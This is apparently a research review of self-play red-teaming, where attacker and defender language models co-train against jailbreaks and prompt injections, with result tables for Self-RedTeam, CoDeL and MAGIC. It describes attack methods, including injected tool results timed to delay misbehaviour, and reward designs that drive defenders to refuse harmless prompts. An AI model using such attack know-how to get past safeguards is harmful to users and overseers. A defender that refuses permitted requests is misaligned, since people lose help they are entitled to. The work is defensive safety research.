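Developers have rarely run the checks that would identify a mediocre stable state, so the evidence on whether their runs ended in one is partial. Training scores show whether progress stalled, and tests on held-out attacks show how weak the defender still was. A comparison run with a frozen attacker shows whether training the attacker alongside the defender helped.

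A run made progress if its models got better against opponents from outside the run. The attacker was exhausted if it stopped finding attacks that worked, even though other attacks still worked against the defender. Calling a standoff a mediocre stable state also requires evidence that further training wouldn't have ended it and that a better defender was possible.

### Self-RedTeam: large gains, then a beaten attacker

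In Self-RedTeam's published training curves, the share of harmless replies settles near 100% while the attacker wins less and less. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* also describes a run that trains the defender without an attacker. That run reached nearly 100% harmless replies sooner but produced a weaker defender.

The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first four columns are attack success rates in per cent. The last two are the share of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmless prompts that the model answered and its win rate against a stronger model on AlpacaEval 2's everyday requests.

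| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Self-play, no private reasoning | 30.8 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 94.8 | 37.7 |
| Defender only, with supervised training | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.2 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
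| Self-play, with supervised training | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play alone cut attack success by 43% to 67% compared with defender-only training. When both methods also included supervised training, the reduction shrank to between a quarter and a third on three tests and disappeared on DAN. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the two versions with supervised training performed similarly on every test except WildJailbreak, where self-play reduced attack success from 25.9% to 21.4%.

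This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an attacker that keeps training. The defender-only model apparently trained only on plain prompts, then faced disguised prompts in the tests. Training against a frozen attacker that kept writing new disguises might have closed much of the gap, as it did in AdvGame.

The version without private reasoning also complicates the explanation that varied attacks made the defender stronger. Its attacker produced the least varied attacks of those Liu's group compared, but its 14-billion-parameter defender was about as safe as the one trained with ordinary self-play. On Llama, however, removing private reasoning left the defender answering only 52.8% of the adversarial harmless prompts.

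The researchers retrained the seven-billion-parameter model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, to check whether the gains came from exploiting WildGuard, the original training judge. They still used WildGuard to score the test. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 86.4% before training to 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the version trained with WildGuard. The gains therefore don't depend on using the same judge for training and testing, although the two judges could share blind spots. The result also suggests that WildGuard's particular mistakes weren't the main reason the defender stayed weak.

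Adaptive attacks exposed more of what remained:

| Model | PAIR, before and after (%) | AutoDAN, before and after (%) | X-Teaming, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| 7B | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| 14B | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks by recombining and mutating earlier ones. X-Teaming plans an attack over several messages. Here it tried ten plans for each of 50 harmful requests, so the drop from 88% to 80% is a drop from 44 requests to 40, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Wen and colleagues repeated the test on the released 7B model with 158 requests. The share of requests for which at least one plan worked fell from 94.9% to 89.9%, but the share of individual plans that worked hardly changed (50.7% to 50.4%).

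X-Teaming's success is weak evidence of a standoff, because Self-RedTeam's game has only one prompt and one reply, and even a defender that played it perfectly might fail in a longer conversation. PAIR and WildJailbreak are more relevant, since they use single prompts that the training attacker could in principle have written. Nearly half of WildJailbreak's attacks still worked on the 7B defender, so the training attacker had stopped winning while many effective attacks remained.

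A better defender than Self-RedTeam's was also possible. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, AdvGame's defender, trained from the same base model, blocked far more WildJailbreak attacks and answered only slightly fewer harmless prompts.

Self-RedTeam therefore made progress, and then its attacker probably ran out of effective attacks. It is unclear whether training was permanently stuck, because it ended after 200 steps. The learning rate was also falling on a schedule designed for 300 steps, and by step 200 it was about a third of its starting value. Smaller updates can make results level off even if the attacker and defender could still improve.

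### CoDeL: freezing one side at a time

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative set of comparisons. Its system, CoDeL, trains AI agents to resist prompt injections. The attacker can insert text into the result of one of the agent's tool calls, and it wins if the agent carries out the inserted instruction.

The researchers first showed that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks can be weak evidence that a defence works. They rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test, so that the agent would do several ordinary steps before the harmful one. They didn't change the goals, the tools or the places where the attack text appeared. The attack success rate against one existing defence, TSGuard, rose from 8.3% to 54.2%.

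CoDeL's attacker is a search procedure built around a fixed model, GLM-5.2, so none of its weights change. For each task it keeps a tree of places to insert text, methods of attack and exact wordings. At each level it follows the branch $v$ with the highest score:

$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde{\Lambda}_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}$$

$N_v$ is the number of times the search has tried the branch, $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ is how many of those tries succeeded, and $N_u$ is the number of visits to the parent branch. $\tilde{\Lambda}_v$ is the average delay before the agent starts to misbehave, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first term is larger for attacks that work and take effect late, and the second is larger for branches the search has rarely tried. The defender first learns from corrected examples and then trains with reinforcement learning on the attacks from the latest search.

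The researchers then froze one side at a time:

| Version | Attack success at the start (%) | Attack success at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides change | 29.4 | 3.2 |
| Attacker frozen | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Defender frozen | 27.3 | 66.2 |

When the defender trained against a fixed set of attacks, AgentDojo's original list, attack success fell to 4.5% within three rounds, then flattened and reached zero six rounds later. The defender had learned what it could from the list, and the remaining rounds had little effect. This plateau was expected and doesn't show how well the defender would handle attacks that weren't on the list.

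The frozen-defender run shows that the search can improve when the defender doesn't change. Without the reward for delay, it levelled off at about 51%. So the fall to 3.2% when both sides changed didn't happen because the attacker was incapable of learning. But the search may still fail against a trained defender even if it succeeds against an untrained one.

The search may also be slow to abandon old methods, because its trees keep their records from round to round. If a branch succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts against an early defender, it would take 15 straight failures to lower its recorded success rate from 80% to 40%, and the search tries only 15 attacks per task in each round.

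The three curves can't be compared directly because each run faced different attacks. On AgentDojo's shared test set, attacks succeeded 36.4% of the time before training, 9.7% after training on the fixed list and 4.2% after full CoDeL training. Training on the fixed list thus achieved about 83% of the improvement, but the search cut the remaining attack success rate by more than half. The search also helped the agent complete tasks when it wasn't under attack, raising its completion rate from 70.4% with the fixed list to 77.9% with full training.

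Yang and colleagues also tested the final defender on AutoDojo and ASPI, two suites that adapt their attacks to the defence. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for the best competing defence they tested. CoDeL also had the lowest rate on attacks saved from the frozen-defender run, but those came from the same kind of search that had trained it. They argue that the defender generalises because of continued pressure from the attacker, but they don't report how the frozen-attacker version did on any of these unseen attacks.

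CoDeL clearly made progress, and the comparison on the test set suggests that changing the attacker during training contributed to it. It is unclear whether attack success finally plateaued because the defender was strong or because the attacker's search ran out of new attacks. Either could trigger the early stopping rule, which ends training if attack success stays below 5% for five rounds in training, or below 3% in validation. A fresh search against the final defender, with empty search trees and preferably a different model proposing the attacks, would help distinguish the two explanations. The attacker's model calls for an entire run cost only about $20.

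### MAGIC: fewer refusals more than fewer jailbreaks

Wen and colleagues presented MAGIC at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its attacker first learns from examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models then take turns training with GRPO, switching every 15 steps, on an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests.

The defender earns 1 point for a safe reply and loses 1 for an unsafe one. It earns another half point for correctly choosing whether to refuse, and loses half a point for choosing wrongly. Suppose a prompt is harmful with probability $p$, and answering a harmful prompt always produces an unsafe reply. The average rewards are

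$$R_{\text{refuse}} = 0.5 + p, \qquad R_{\text{answer}} = 1.5 - 3p$$

Refusing is better whenever $p$ is above 25%. CoDeL's rewards similarly imply that an agent that must either follow a suspicious instruction or stop should stop when the chance of an attack is above 27%. Under either set of rewards, a defender that can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones should refuse many of the harmless ones.

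Wen and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler versions. The no-game version trains the defender on plain prompts with no attacker. The defender-only version trains it against a frozen attacker, which can still write new disguises because it learned from the examples first. Self-RedTeam uses the name "defender-only" for a different setup, and Wen and colleagues' version is the better test of whether the attacker needs to keep learning.

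The table gives percentages. The average combines the two kinds of mistake on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts.

| Model and training | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Average | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, none | 70.1 | 0.8 | 35.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 7B, no game | 2.4 | 50.4 | 26.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 7B, defender only | 12.7 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen 7B, full method | 19.8 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
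| Llama 8B, none | 65.9 | 0.8 | 33.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama 8B, no game | 7.3 | 48.8 | 28.1 | 3.6 |
| Llama 8B, defender only | 2.8 | 32.0 | 17.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama 8B, full method | 28.1 | 4.4 | 16.3 | 3.6 |

Defender-only training blocked more attacks than the full method on both models, but it also refused more harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak the two differences are nearly equal in size, so training the attacker mainly reduced wrongful refusals at the expense of letting more attacks through. The XSTest results are a better argument for training the attacker, because the full method refused far fewer safe prompts there. Rewarding the attacker for wrongful refusals encourages it to find harmless prompts that the defender refuses, which gives the defender practice in answering them.

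Some of these numbers are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. For attacks on the no-game Qwen defender, the main text gives 12.7% and the appendix gives 2.4%. For the full method on Llama, the main results give 14.7% and the appendix gives 28.1%. If 14.7% is correct, the full method would clearly beat defender-only training on WildJailbreak too.

Both sides improved against outside opponents. The researchers had the trained attacker and an untrained one each rewrite 600 harmful requests once. The trained attacker succeeded more often against the original Qwen model (58.0% compared with 37.3%), and also against Llama, Mistral and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it had no advantage against MAGIC's own defender, which it had trained against, succeeding 9.0% of the time compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker.

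Other attacks did much better against that defender. On HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded 25.3% of the time and TAP 35.6%, down from 44.4% and 63.8% before training. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded more than half the time. These methods get several tries, so they should succeed more often than a single rewrite. But an untrained Qwen model wrote their attacks, so a modest model with more attempts could find weaknesses that MAGIC's attacker no longer exploited.

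MAGIC is the strongest candidate for a mediocre stable state among these three runs, because the attacker had stopped improving while the defender was still weak. A penalty for drifting from the reference model can't explain the attacker's stall, since MAGIC doesn't use one. Small groups may have contributed. With four attempts per group and a 9% success rate, only about 31% of groups would contain both a success and a failure.

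It is still unproven that published training runs end in weak standoffs. Defender-only training produced a defender that blocked more attacks but was not clearly better overall. Nobody has shown that the attacker and defender would stay where they were if training continued. Model size also matters. With 14 billion parameters, the trained defender reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 79.1% to 30.3%, so the 7B model's weakness may be partly due to its limited capacity.

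The judge is another possible cause. The 7B model's rate of harmful replies to HarmBench's plain requests fell from 25.0% to 1.9% when scored by Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the training rewards, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% when scored by GPT-4o. We would expect such a gap to appear after training if the defender had learned to write replies that Qwen3Guard rates as harmless. But the two tests used different software, and the 14B model didn't show this pattern. Its rate fell by 8.8 points when scored by Qwen3Guard and by 11.6 when scored by GPT-4o.

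### Verdicts on the other runs

A defender's training curve can flatten even while the defender is losing. In Tava's co-trained run, the defender's loss fell from about 0.62 to below 0.06, and in the last five rounds it ranked the safe reply above the harmful one in all the training pairs checked. Yet most new attacks still succeeded at the end of the run. The run did not end in a standoff, because the defender fit its training data but failed to keep up with the attacker.

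*CHASE* stopped training while its defender was still improving on held-out attacks. The third cycle improved the defender less than half as much as the second, but a fourth might well have improved it further.

| Run | Verdict | Evidence that could change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Progress, then probably an exhausted attacker | A longer run at a steady learning rate, and a comparison with a frozen attacker that writes new prompts |
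| CoDeL | Progress, with an undecided plateau | A fresh search against the final defender |
| MAGIC | Progress, then possibly a mediocre stable state | A fresh attacker, a longer run and repeated runs |
| AdvGame | Progress by the defender, mostly achieved with a fixed attacker too | Adaptive attacks on the fixed-attacker version |
| AdvGRPO | Undecidable after its rewards levelled off at about 500 steps | Fresh attackers trained against defenders from before and after that point |
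| GPT-Red's controlled runs | Progress on both sides | Fresh attackers trained against successive defenders |
| *CHASE* | Progress with diminishing returns | More cycles |
| Tava's co-trained run | A defender that fell behind | More defender training per round |

The conclusion about the controlled GPT-Red runs by Wallace and colleagues is the best supported, because it is based on cross-play and held-out attacks. For AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the defender as it was when rewards levelled off, so their results can't show whether the attacker was stuck or had little left to gain.

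The Self-RedTeam, CoDeL and MAGIC papers don't report training a new attacker from scratch against the final defender. PAIR, X-Teaming and AutoDojo adapt to their target, but they search with existing models without updating their weights. They can show that a defender is weak, as they did for MAGIC, but if they fail, that is only limited evidence that the defender is strong.

Repeated runs are also scarce. Self-RedTeam's curves and CoDeL's main results average three runs, while MAGIC gives no measure of spread for its comparisons. MAGIC also reports two different figures for the same Llama method, and the gap between them is larger than many of the gaps between methods. None of the three projects trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters. In Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, a larger attacker might find attacks that the smaller ones missed, but a larger defender might also be easier to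 train to recognise them, so it is unclear from these runs which side would benefit more from larger models.
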